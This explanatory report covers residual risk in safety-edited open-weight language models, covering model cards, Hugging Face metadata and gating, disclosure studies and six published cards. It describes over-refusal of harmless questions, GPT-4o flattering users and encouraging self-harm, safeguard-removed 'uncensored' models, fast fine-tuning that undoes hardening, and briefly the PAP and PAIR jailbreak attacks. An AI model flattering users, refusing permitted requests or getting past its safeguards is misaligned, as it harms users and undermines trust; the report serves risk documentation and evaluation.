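# Documenting residual risk in safety-edited versions of open-weight AI models

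## What a safety-edited model is and what risk remains after the edit

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they determine how the model responds to any input. A safety edit changes the weights to strengthen or remove the model's safeguards against harmful requests. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the edit, including risk that nobody has measured. People who publish an edited model usually attach a model card, which describes the model, its tests, its limits and its uses, and this is the natural place to record residual risk.

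### Open weights, hubs and derivatives

Developers of most models described as open publish the weights but withhold the training code and data, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Publishing the weights is enough to put a model beyond its developer's control. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. With open weights, users can trivially disable any filter, and no central party can monitor what they do with the model, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In November 2025, the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put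 open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models in capability.

People share these models on hubs, which are public sites that host models for download. Hugging Face is the largest, and Kaggle Models is another. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Many of those models are derivatives, made by changing the weights of an existing model, called the parent.

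Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards* distinguishes four ways a derivative can relate to its parent. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on much less data than the original training used. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a user loads on top of the parent. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, so the model fits on a cheaper machine.

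Derivatives can have their own derivatives, and a model's lineage is its chain of parents. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one example, a language model in IBM's Granite series had 146 descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen direct children were quantisations and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had children. The other 128 models therefore descend from the work of two publishers, and any change those two made to the safeguards, on purpose or by accident, was the starting point for all 128. The Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is far larger. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in a summer 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, and put the growth at roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day.

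### Kinds of safety edit

Developers generally train a chat model to refuse some harmful requests before they release it. A safety edit changes that starting point, and publishers have several ways of making one:

- Further training on refusals. The publisher trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or on preference pairs, in which each request comes with a better and a worse answer.
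- Removal of dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. The goal is a model that cannot help with, say, a weapon, whatever it is willing to do, though Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to take out once a model has learned it.
- A safety adapter. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, built one from a well-behaved parent and attached it to many of that parent's derivatives without retraining them. An operator can detach it again.
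- Direct changes to the weights. Here the publisher calculates a correction and adds it to the existing weights, or deletes some of them, with little or no further training.
- Removal of safeguards. The publisher changes the weights so that the model refuses less, or hardly at all.

These categories overlap somewhat, since a publisher can also store the result of refusal training as an adapter.

Edits of the last kind are common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models with safeguards removed, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. The figures are rough. 10a Labs found candidates mainly by searching for telltale keywords and checking the output of known producers, then had a language model sort them, so it could easily have missed a derivative with an innocuous name from an unknown account.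 It also counted repositories, and two repositories can hold the same weights. But Casper and colleagues also put the number of such text models in the thousands.

A safety edit is defined by intent, so the term excludes a large group of models whose safety has changed unintentionally. Fine-tuning a model to write better code is not a safety edit, for example, but Han and Takahashi warn that such training can weaken the model's inherited safeguards without anyone noticing.

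In an invented example, a small team further trains an 8-billion-parameter English chat model on 2,000 preference pairs so that it refuses more harmful requests. The team wants to publish the edited model on a hub and has to write its model card.

### Four parts of residual risk

The term "residual risk" comes from general risk management. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the definition from the standards body ISO, which is the risk remaining after risk treatment. For the invented model, the treatment is the training on 2,000 pairs. ISO's note to the definition, reproduced in the *Residual Risk* entry of the drilling industry's glossary, the IADC Lexicon, says that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. Even an honest list of the failures testers saw is therefore an incomplete account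 of the residual risk.

NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is low or high. It defines risk in terms of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The usual safety score for a chat model, the harmful-answer rate, is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers in a harmful way. This rate bears only on likelihood, and only for the requests in the test.

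In *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists its framework's recommended outcomes, NIST advises organisations to document the residual risks to downstream acquirers and end users, as well as the risks they will not or cannot measure. NIST is now revising the framework, and it wrote the 2023 text for AI systems of every sort, without breaking down residual risk for an edited chat model. Dividing that risk into four parts works reasonably well, because a publisher finds out about each part in a different way.

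Some failures show up in testing. Suppose the team asks the invented model for a message that will frighten a former partner, and the model writes one. That answer counts toward the harmful-answer rate, and an edit nearly always leaves some such answers. Han and Takahashi cite one earlier method, SafetyLock, whose developers reported cutting the rate from about 60% to under 1% on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. At a rate of 1%, a model would still answer 100 of 10,000 harmful requests, assuming that real requests resemble the ones in the test.

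A further part of the risk lies in conditions that nobody tested. A user might make the same request about the former partner in Portuguese, present it as a scene for a novel, or work up to it over twenty friendly messages. Chae and colleagues name role-play and gradual escalation over several turns as realistic kinds of misuse, and find that the general disclaimers on many model cards do little to help readers judge them. Large test sets do not remove the problem. Han and Takahashi used 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks, but they don't claim that their adapter withstands attackers who adapt to it or who have access to the model's internals, as everyone who downloads an open-weight model does. If the team later tests the invented model in Portuguese, any failures it finds become part of the measured risk, but the other languages remain untested.

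The edit can also cause harm. For example, a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the edited model refuses to answer because the question involves toxic gas. This is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and here it withholds safety advice from someone who needs it. An edit can also weaken general abilities, such as arithmetic or following long instructions. Han and Takahashi therefore scored over-refusal and general ability separately from safety. On small models from Meta's Llama family, their adapter raised the safety score by about 8.5 percentage points with little change in the other two. On small Qwen models, safety gains came with a clearer increase in over-refusal or loss of ability, depending on how they built the adapter. A publisher therefore cannot assume that a method with mild side effects on one parent model will have mild side effects on another.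 If the edit removes safeguards, the additional harmful answers also count as harm caused by the edit.

Finally, the edit may not last. Suppose a shop downloads the invented model and fine-tunes it on old customer emails so that it writes in the shop's style. Nothing in the emails concerns safety, but the refusals weaken, and the shop has no reason to check. Removing the edit deliberately is even easier. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, current methods of hardening a model by fine-tuning can be reversed in minutes with dozens of training examples. The team will probably never hear of these changes, but it can warn people on the model card that further changes may undo the edit.

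### Where model cards come from

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), before the current generation of chat models. It is a record of one to two pages to accompany any trained model that a developer releases. They worried that people discovered systematic errors only after a system was in use. They cited Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face.

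The proposed card had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups, so that a good average could not hide poor performance for some people. For a safety edit, the closest equivalent is probably a breakdown by type of harmful request and by language. They also wanted the intended use section to list out-of-scope uses, an idea they took from warning labels on food and toys. One of their sample warnings was that a model was unsuitable for texts shorter than 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

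Model cards were meant for a wide readership, including engineers choosing between models, companies deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. A card that only machine-learning specialists can follow does not serve that purpose.

The original model card proposal suits safety-edited derivatives poorly in two ways. First, its worked examples were detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments, each with one narrow task. The improper uses of a smile detector are much easier to list than those of a chat model that will attempt almost any task. Second, the proposal appears to be written for people who trained the model themselves, with an entry for the model's version but none for a parent model. Hugging Face has since made the card the front page of each model's repository and added a field for the parent,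 but Laufer and colleagues find that cards get shorter and more formulaic with successive generations of derivatives.

### Why a derivative is harder to document

Mitchell and colleagues conceded that even an original developer might be unable to describe its training data in full. The publisher of a derivative is worse off, since it may never have seen that data. The team behind the invented model knows its own 2,000 preference pairs thoroughly but almost nothing about the far larger body of text used to train the parent. One result is what Chae and colleagues call "hidden heritage", where people downstream cannot tell whether a model's safety behaviour or style of refusing came from an earlier system, for instance through training the parent on another model's output. If the invented model refuses a request, the refusal may come from the team's edit, the parent, or an earlier model that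 no card mentions.

Testing has the same difficulty. NIST observes of third-party components in general that the developer may not disclose which risk measures it used. The team may then be unable to rerun the parent model's original safety tests and have to choose others, whose results it cannot compare with the developer's. The team may also lack money. Han and Takahashi describe organisations that take models from hubs without the original training recipe or the budget to redo the safety training in full, and a small team of volunteers will usually have a smaller budget still.

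Mistakes in an open-weight model are also hard to reverse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Derivatives spread in the same way, often through people the publisher has never met. 10a Labs found that others had repackaged each original model in its census 2.4 times on average, and that these copies stay available under other accounts and on other sites after the original is gone. The census covered only models with safeguards removed, but other open-weight models can be copied in the same way. If the team discovers a serious fault in the invented model, it can correct the card or delete the page, but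 a quantised copy elsewhere will still have the old card or none. Casper and colleagues add that when a model has passed through many hands in several countries, it is harder to establish who is accountable for the harm it does.

The team has access to the parent model's weights, so it can send the same requests to the parent and the edited model and see what the edit changed.

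## What hubs ask for and how much published cards disclose

After comparing the invented model with its parent, the team can report the differences in a model card, which on Hugging Face is a text file in the model's repository. The file begins with metadata, short labelled entries that the hub's software uses for search and filtering, followed by free text for human readers. Hugging Face supplies a form for the metadata and a template for the text, but leaves almost all of the content to the publisher.

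### The card template

Hugging Face asks publishers to describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, its training, the datasets used and its evaluation results. Publishers can click a button to fill the model card with standard headings, according to Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* explains what belongs under each heading and who should write it. A developer supplies the training details and results. A "sociotechnic", who might be a lawyer, ethicist or sociologist, writes about bias and risks. A project organiser describes the model's uses and acts as the contact for updates. One person can hold several roles. On a team as small as the invented one, whoever ran the training will probably write about the risks too.

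Hugging Face marks many headings as optional, and its choices are awkward for derivatives. The line for the parent model is optional, while the lines for funders and carbon emissions are not. The heading most directly concerned with safety testing, "Societal Impact Assessment", is also optional. Its sample questions are whether the model is safe for children and whether anyone has tested it for risks involving violence or non-consensual intimate imagery. The headings for out-of-scope use and for bias, risks and limitations are not marked optional. In practice, a publisher can delete any heading or skip the card. Two of the 500 most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined had no card.

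The template covers some parts of residual risk better than others. The hypothetical team could report failures seen in testing under "Results", and over-refusal under the heading for limitations, which Hugging Face defines as likely failure modes. Untested conditions are harder to place because Hugging Face asks for known or foreseeable issues, and a team that never tested the model in Portuguese may not see that gap as an issue. The template has no heading for how easily further training could undo the edit, and no column for comparing the parent model's score with the derivative's. The team can add its own headings, and Chae and colleagues have proposed a separate safety card with a section for gaps in evaluation.

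### Metadata for parents and test results

The most useful metadata entry for a derivative is probably the name of its parent model. When a publisher enters it in the `base_model` field, Hugging Face shows the parent on the derivative's page and lets users search for all the parent's derivatives. Another field, `base_model_relation`, records whether the derivative is an adapter, a merge, a quantisation or a fine-tune. If the publisher leaves this field empty, the hub infers the relationship.

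None of the four values relates to safety. The invented model and a model trained to stop refusing are both fine-tunes. Publishers can add custom tags to tell the two apart, but each publisher chooses its own words, so a search for one tag will miss models that carry another.

Other fields hold the licence, the languages and the training datasets. The licence can be a standard one or a custom one with a name and a link. Another field identifies a newer version of the model. If the team published a corrected model, it could fill in this field on the old card to show visitors a link to the replacement.

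Publishers can also enter test scores as metadata. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes a newer format, still labelled a work in progress, in which the publisher gives a benchmark dataset, a task and a score. The date, source and notes on the set-up are optional, so publishers can enter a score without explaining how it was obtained. They can use only benchmarks that are registered on the hub and that Hugging Face has added to its list of permitted ones. The examples in *Evaluation Results*, such as GPQA and GSM8K, test knowledge and reasoning. If the invented team wrote its own requests to measure refusals, its harmful-answer rate fits most naturally in the text of the card.

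Anyone can propose a score for someone else's model on Hugging Face. The score appears on the model's page with a "community" badge while the proposal is open, but the model's author can remove a disputed score by closing the proposal. The team behind the invented model could therefore take down a bad benchmark result posted by an outsider. A "verified" badge means that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a particular testing tool. This is decent evidence that the score is real, but not evidence that the benchmark covers the risks a user of the model would face.

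### Access gating and the content warning

A publisher can also gate a model, so that users have to request access before they download it. The Hugging Face checklist recommends gating for models with dual-use concerns, meaning people could use them for harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Gating is off by default. When a publisher turns it on, Hugging Face approves every request automatically unless the publisher changes that setting too. With automatic approval, users get the files once they share their username and email address and answer any questions the publisher has added. Automatic approval is also the default when an organisation gates a collection of models.

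With the default settings, anyone willing to share an email address can download a gated model. Gating still gives the publisher a list of contacts. If the invented team found a serious fault, it could write to everyone on the list, but not to people who had obtained a copy elsewhere.

The Not-For-All-Audiences tag is a content warning. Visitors to a tagged repository have to click through a message to reach the card, though users can turn the message off permanently in their account settings. Publishers decide whether to use the tag. Other people can propose it, but it takes effect only once the publisher accepts the proposal. Even Hugging Face staff sometimes propose the tag this way, as no-mad did in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, a request on one publisher's repository.

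The message also warns of sensitive and potentially harmful content only in general terms, so a reader cannot tell whether the model generates sexual images or is a chat model without safeguards.

### Who checks a card

Software checks the format of some metadata. For example, the hub's form checks that the entry for the model's task is valid, and the Python tool in Hugging Face's *Repository Cards* has a setting to ignore metadata errors. Hugging Face's guides to cards, releases and moderation don't describe any step to confirm that the named parent model is correct or that a harmful-answer rate came from an actual test.

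Readers who spot a false claim in a model card can report the repository. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, they choose a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that does not work, or something else) and write a description, and the report opens a public discussion. In serious cases, Hugging Face can disable access to the repository. But such a complaint depends on somebody testing the model and comparing the results with the card, which takes time and some skill.

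Two other large catalogues, Amazon's JumpStart and Microsoft's, control access somewhat differently. In JumpStart, a user who accepts a gated model's licence agreement can run the model and fine-tune it. Amazon's *Restrict access to JumpStart gated models* explains how a customer's administrator can block fine-tuning. Nobody can block it once a user has downloaded the weights from Hugging Face. Microsoft's catalogue relists some models from Hugging Face and relies on the controls there. One listing, Microsoft's *roblox-roblox-pii-classifier*, sends users to Hugging Face to ask the model's authors for access.

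### What the counts show

Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. According to Chae and colleagues' summary, the cards were notably weak on limitations and evaluation, two of the things a person most needs to know about before using a model. Four later studies also find large gaps, though their numbers differ widely.

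Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), started with the 700,072 repositories on Hugging Face in mid-June 2024 and kept 456,545 after dropping gated repositories and models that were not ready to use. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics, marking each as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Chae and colleagues searched for safety keywords in the cards of the 500 models with the most downloads on 11 January 2026.

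The fourth study used a software tool to read the cards. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated an AI bill of materials for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of details such as a model's datasets, licence and limitations, similar to the parts lists that companies keep for ordinary software. The generator came from OWASP, an organisation that works on software security.

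| Study | Models or cards | What counted as disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, June 2024 | Documentation of risks | 2.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Safety risk assessment in the inventory | 9.8% |
| Erfan and colleagues | The same models | Technical limitations in the inventory | 16.7% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Safety evaluation, detailed or merely mentioned | about 65% |
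| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-related content | 75.2% |

The figures must differ partly because the studies chose different models. Chakraborti and colleagues included a vast number of amateur projects, while Chae and colleagues looked only at the most popular models. Differences in definitions probably matter just as much, and the highest figure is based on a very loose definition.

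Chae and colleagues took their keywords from NIST's list of generative AI risks and sorted them into 12 categories. The most common category was information security, which appeared in the documentation of 288 of the 500 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, with 256. The second count almost certainly overstates how many models' documentation discusses those dangers, because the keywords are too broad. Both categories include the word "capabilities", so a card that advertises "improved coding capabilities" counts towards both without mentioning any risk. Other keywords are about as broad. "Availability" counts as information security, and "synthetic", as in synthetic training data, counts as obscene or abusive content.

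The share of these cards that actually discuss safety is therefore probably well below 75.2%. The list also fits safety edits poorly because it lacks the terms "refusal" and "jailbreak" (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards).

Mamirov and colleagues took a better approach by grading how much detail each card gave, but their sample is small. They describe it as diverse, not random, and more than 90% of the cards covered computing requirements, so these cards were probably better documented than most. Their figures also don't match their claim that safety-critical topics often fall below 50%. Safety evaluation stands at about 65%, bias and out-of-scope use at about 60% each, and only interpretability, at about 20%, is clearly below half. Their more useful finding is that cards that did cover safety evaluation often did so superficially.

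In a separate exercise, Mamirov and colleagues scored the disclosures of 50 open and closed models, using all the public material they could find, including technical reports and blog posts. Three language models graded each topic by majority vote. The 50 models together lost 74% of the available points for deceptive behaviour, 62% for hallucinations and 58% for child safety. Even readers who look far beyond the model card will often find little on these subjects.

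### A zero that comes from the software

Erfan and colleagues report that none of the 97,940 inventories has an entry for intended use. Six other fields in the model-card category, including ethical considerations, metrics and information about training, are also empty in every file. Erfan and colleagues treat these as gaps in the documentation, but that explanation is very hard to believe.

Hugging Face's template has a section on uses. If one publisher in a thousand had filled it in, there should be about 98 entries. Mamirov and colleagues found out-of-scope uses, a closely related topic, in roughly 60% of their cards. The inventories are also inconsistent, since they list training datasets for 39% of models and training settings for 25%, but record no information about training for any model.

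Erfan and colleagues concede that limitations in the generator's extraction logic may affect which fields appear, and that very probably happened here. One possible reason is that publishers use different headings. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names across the 100 cards and the documents of five leading AI models, including 97 for usage information alone. Another is that the generator never looks for intended use, which could only be settled by inspecting its code. In either case, the zero is not evidence of how many cards state what a model is for.

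This also casts some doubt on the other figures. Software that misses every statement of intended use could easily miss some statements about limitations, in which case 17% and 10% are too low. It can also overcount, because it counts a field as present whatever the quality of the content. Nearly every inventory had a description of the model, for example, but only 211 had one that went beyond a placeholder. The figures are therefore rough, but they suggest that many models in regular use have no recognisable account of their risks. The figures are no better for text-generation models, which are the closest to the invented one and made up 84% of the sample. About 16% of them covered limitations and 9% covered safety risk.

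### Which publishers disclose more

Within the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found no sign that more popular models have better cards. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords. The developer mattered more. Models from Meta and Google tended to have many of the keywords, while Alibaba's Qwen models tended to have few. Keyword counts are a crude measure of depth, so the study could have missed a modest link between downloads and depth, and the result does not cover the millions of models outside the top 500.

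Signs of general care are more informative about disclosure. Among models with a licence, a declared dataset and a linked paper, Erfan and colleagues found documented limitations for 37% and a safety risk assessment for 29%. Among the 18,667 models with none of these, the figures were 2.9% and 1.3%. The generator's errors may affect both groups, but they would have to differ greatly between the groups to explain a gap this large.

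Chakraborti and colleagues also found a partial link between testing and risk disclosure in 7,902 models that met two common definitions of open source and had enough information for statistical analysis. Publishers who reported an evaluation were considerably more likely to document risks, after adjusting for project characteristics.

The pattern changed among 789 of these models that had competed in the first edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of language models, which ran from May 2023 to June 2024. Models with higher scores were less likely to come with documentation of risks and limitations. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that the incentive to perform well works against accountability. Their data show only a correlation, and the leaderboard ranked accuracy, not safety. But a publisher who advertises a derivative by its refusal score has a similar incentive,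 and readers would be unwise to take a good score as a sign that the rest of the card is thorough.

### From parent to derivative

Laufer and colleagues found that model cards tend to get shorter and more formulaic with each generation of derivatives. Even when the original model is well documented, the versions made from it will probably come with less information.

A short card can be enough for a quantised copy. The publisher can link to the parent's card and add a few lines about what changed, and the Hugging Face checklist advises such publishers to document differences in performance. A safety-edited model needs more than a link, because the parent's safety results no longer apply to it.

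Long cards can mislead for the same reason. In the scoring by Erfan and colleagues, 269 models tied for the highest mark, 68.7 out of 100. A large share were quantised or repackaged versions of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma, and some of their cards may largely repeat the original developer's text. If the invented team pasted the parent's card into its own repository, a keyword search would find plenty about safety, but the harmful-answer rate on the card would be the parent model's.

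## What the pages of actual safety-edited models say

A keyword search would count a card copied from the parent model, so a useful count of safety documentation has to consider what each card is about. Han and Takahashi made the best such count available while choosing models for their experiments. Of the 2,688 derivatives of four small models they collected, only 147 (about 5%) had a card that documented any safety-related intent or measure.

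### How the count worked

Han and Takahashi used a snapshot of Hugging Face taken on 7 January 2026. They picked the four text-generation models with the most fine-tunes among those that had one to two billion parameters and had been released since September 2024. They then downloaded the model card of every fine-tune and adapter listed under these models.

A keyword filter kept 1,298 cards that contained terms for training methods, such as "LoRA", or for safety, such as "alignment" or "refusal". A language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then classified each of these cards on four yes-or-no questions: whether the card documented the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures. Han and Takahashi repeated the procedure for one model with 8 billion parameters and one with 27 billion.

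| Parent | Derivatives | Kept by the filter | Method documented | Dataset documented | Safety note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models of 1–2 billion parameters | 2,688 | 1,298 | 1,060 | 362 | 147 (5.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 2,322 | 2,085 | 815 | 324 (9.7%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 114 | 105 | 57 | 12 (9.1%) |

The percentages are shares of all derivatives, including those the filter dropped. Even among the small models' cards that reached the judge, only 11% had a safety note. Families also differed widely. Of all derivatives of Google's small Gemma model, 11% had a safety note, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek's.

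These figures don't show how many publishers made a safety edit and failed to document it. Most derivatives have some other purpose, such as writing code, and their publishers may have had no safety work to describe. The count also leaves out derivatives whose publishers never named the parent, and who probably also write less about safety. The judge was a small model and will have made some mistakes in both directions. Han and Takahashi read some of the top-scoring cards themselves, but they were choosing models for testing.

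The standard for a safety note was also generous. In their list of the models they went on to test, Han and Takahashi marked all three models whose listed task was refusal removal as having a safety note, because the cards disclosed the removal. They gave a model for calling software tools a "yes" for mentioning refusal penalties. They gave a "no" to two models, listed under instruction following, that their publishers had trained on harmful examples. The 147 notes therefore probably include some from publishers who had weakened the safeguards.

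A safety note is also a weak guide to a model's behaviour. One small model that had a note and was trained on a content-safety dataset scored 14 points below the original developer's chat version on safety tests, while another with no note scored 6 points above it. Han and Takahashi call such notes "a poor prior" for deciding which models need attention.

### Six sets of documentation

For six models that publishers made to be safer or to use in safety work, the documentation ranges from a formal report to a page with no results.

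The longest document is OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), which covers two models that check content against a written policy. Alibaba's Qwen team published a card for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of its own 4-billion-parameter chat model. *Qwen3-0.6B-safety-math*, by an individual, wang1r, documents a much smaller derivative. *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is a single card for a family of 18 models. *RealSafe-R1-7B* and the far larger model in Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("framework") are both hardened versions of DeepSeek reasoning models.

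Two of the six fit the definition of a safety edit only loosely. OpenAI trained its models to label harmful content, not to refuse harmful requests. EleutherAI trained its family of 18 models from scratch, mostly on filtered data, and later changed the weights of eight of them.

| Publisher or card | The edit | Tests reported | Gaps admitted | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fine-tuning to label content under a policy | Classification; in chat, harmful requests, jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, languages, factual errors and bias | Slow, and sometimes less accurate than a dedicated classifier; language tests cover chat only | Classifying content, not chat |
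| Qwen | Reinforcement learning that rewards safe, helpful answers and penalises needless refusals | Safety by two measures, refusals, general ability | None | Not stated |
| wang1r | Fine-tuning on maths and on preference pairs, then a merge with the parent | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, over-refusal, maths, general ability | More over-refusal than the parent | Not stated |
| EleutherAI | Filtered training data, with later edits to some models | Biology knowledge, general ability | English only; repetitive; may produce harmful text | Research, not deployment |
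| *RealSafe-R1-7B* | Fine-tuning on unnamed safety data | Refusals on one set of requests, alone and under two attacks; reasoning | None | Not stated |
| Zhejiang University and Huawei | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on safety data in Chinese and English | No results given | None | Not stated |

Only OpenAI and EleutherAI state an intended use, and they are also the only two that rule out any uses. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it can't show how common such statements are.

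### Testing a use that the publisher advises against

OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning its two open-weight gpt-oss models. A user supplies a policy, such as a forum's rules on harassment, and the model reasons about whether a post breaks them. OpenAI recommends the models for this task but advises against using them to chat with end users, for which it considers the original gpt-oss models better. It tested them in chat anyway, because anyone who downloads an open model can use it that way.

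OpenAI tested the models on their intended use by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the expected label under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with about 32% for each parent. Even the larger model got more than half of the items wrong on at least one policy. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better, and that its models may be too slow and expensive to run on everything posted to a platform.

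The chat results are more mixed than OpenAI's summary suggests. On its harder test, built from conversations that resemble real use, each model gave a smaller share of safe answers than its parent in nine of 11 categories. OpenAI describes "some minor degradations in certain categories" and calls the models generally on par with their parents. But in the category for self-harm intent, the larger model's share of safe answers fell from 95.0% to 86.4%, so its share of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 13.6%. That is not minor for anyone who deploys the model publicly. Some scores improved, considerably so for the smaller model in two categories of sexual content. Readers can see these changes only because OpenAI published the parents' scores next to the new ones.

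OpenAI also reports that the smaller model did worse than its parent on one test, and says more research is needed to understand why. In the test, a developer's instructions forbid the model to output a certain phrase, and a user tries to trick it into doing so. The smaller model passed 43.9% of the time, compared with 66.1% for its parent. The table labels both columns of new results with the larger model's name, so readers have to infer that the last column belongs to the smaller one.

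The language tests used a professionally translated set of knowledge questions in 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model averaged 80.9%, close to its parent's 81.3%. OpenAI warns twice that these results describe chat and don't directly assess classification, so there is no figure for classification, the model's main use, in any particular language. A moderator who wants to sort posts in Swahili would have to test the model first.

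On biological and cyber risks, OpenAI relied on its earlier worst-case estimates for the parent models, reasoning that the fine-tuning had used no additional data on either subject. This argument is reasonable, and readers can judge it for themselves because OpenAI states it openly. The report has no test of over-refusal in chat and no discussion of whether further training would weaken the models' refusals.

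### Scores that are hard to interpret

Five of the six publishers compare their model with a parent or baseline. These comparisons are of limited use if the model card doesn't include how the test worked.

Qwen's card has two columns of safety rates, headed with the names of two other models, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, which were apparently the judges. With the model's step-by-step thinking switched off, one column shows 86.5% and the other 98.1%. If both judged the same answers, one rated 13.5% of them harmful and the other 1.9%, a sevenfold difference. The card doesn't explain the gap or name the test requests. Qwen deserves some credit for publishing both numbers rather than only the better one.

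Qwen's penalty for needless refusals seems to have worked. The refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 5.3% with thinking off, though again the card doesn't identify the requests. With thinking on, the score on a difficult science test fell from 55.9% to 51.2%, and Qwen doesn't comment on the drop.

The RealSafe card reports that the parent model refused 55.1% of the malicious requests in StrongReject, a public test set, and the edited model refused 99.8%. The card also gives results for two attacks, labelled only "PAP" and "PAIR". PAP rewords a request using persuasion techniques, and PAIR has a second model rewrite the request repeatedly until it gets through. Under PAIR, the edited model refused 89.9%, so about one request in ten got something other than a refusal. The PAIR result is probably the most useful figure on the card for judging residual risk, but readers who don't know the abbreviations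 may overlook it.

The same card says the model retained its reasoning abilities. Its maths and science scores held up, but its coding score fell from 38.2% to 34.7%. The card reports no test of over-refusal. The reasoning results show that the model does not refuse everything, but it could still often refuse harmless questions. The card lists English and Chinese as supported languages, but its only evidence of safer behaviour in Chinese is a single example.

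By contrast, wang1r admits the edit's main side effect in a line of the card headed "Known trade-off". With thinking off, the average harmful-answer rate over seven sets of requests fell from 36.8% to 8.0%. Over-refusal rose from 35% to about 49% on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The model had three downloads in the month before the page was saved, so a publisher evidently doesn't need a large audience or staff to disclose bad news.

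Even this card is selective. wang1r reports that the model equalled or beat its parent on 25 of 34 general tests and names several of the gains, but none of the nine losses. The card also omits the names of the seven sets of harmful requests and the judge model. wang1r attributes the over-refusal to the model's small size but offers no evidence for this on the card.

### What "safe" refers to

Zhejiang University and Huawei describe a training process that ends with a full evaluation of safety and general performance. They write that the model is markedly safer and keeps its reasoning ability, but their page includes no scores for either claim. The page lists the hardware as at least eight of Huawei's Atlas servers.

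The developers built the model's safety data on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". Huawei called the model "nearly 100 percent successful" at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics, according to The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*. Chinese regulators require models to reflect "socialist values" before public release. A developer abroad might choose this model because it resists requests about weapons or fraud, without realising that it also avoids political questions. Some of those refusals would be called over-refusal in other safety-edited models.

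EleutherAI uses one card for 18 models, so parts of it don't fit every model. The card opens with the finding that filtering dangerous material out of the training data produces models that resist tampering. This text also appears on the page of the unfiltered baseline, and readers have to find the right row of a table to learn that the model is unfiltered. The card also says the models "have not undergone any post-training" (training after the main run), but the same table lists post-training for eight of them. Hugging Face could not draw the model's family tree because the metadata lists the model as its own parent.

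Still, that card's description of its models' limits is among the clearest of the six. EleutherAI describes the models as research tools that don't follow instructions and work only in English. On the biology tests, the unfiltered baseline averaged 39.7% and the version with strong filtering throughout averaged 29.9%, with almost no change in general ability. EleutherAI tested no other hazard and invites researchers to try filtering for other risks. It also asks outsiders to look for cases where the filtering resists tampering less than its own experiments suggest. None of the other five publishers discusses whether its safeguards would survive an attempt to remove them.

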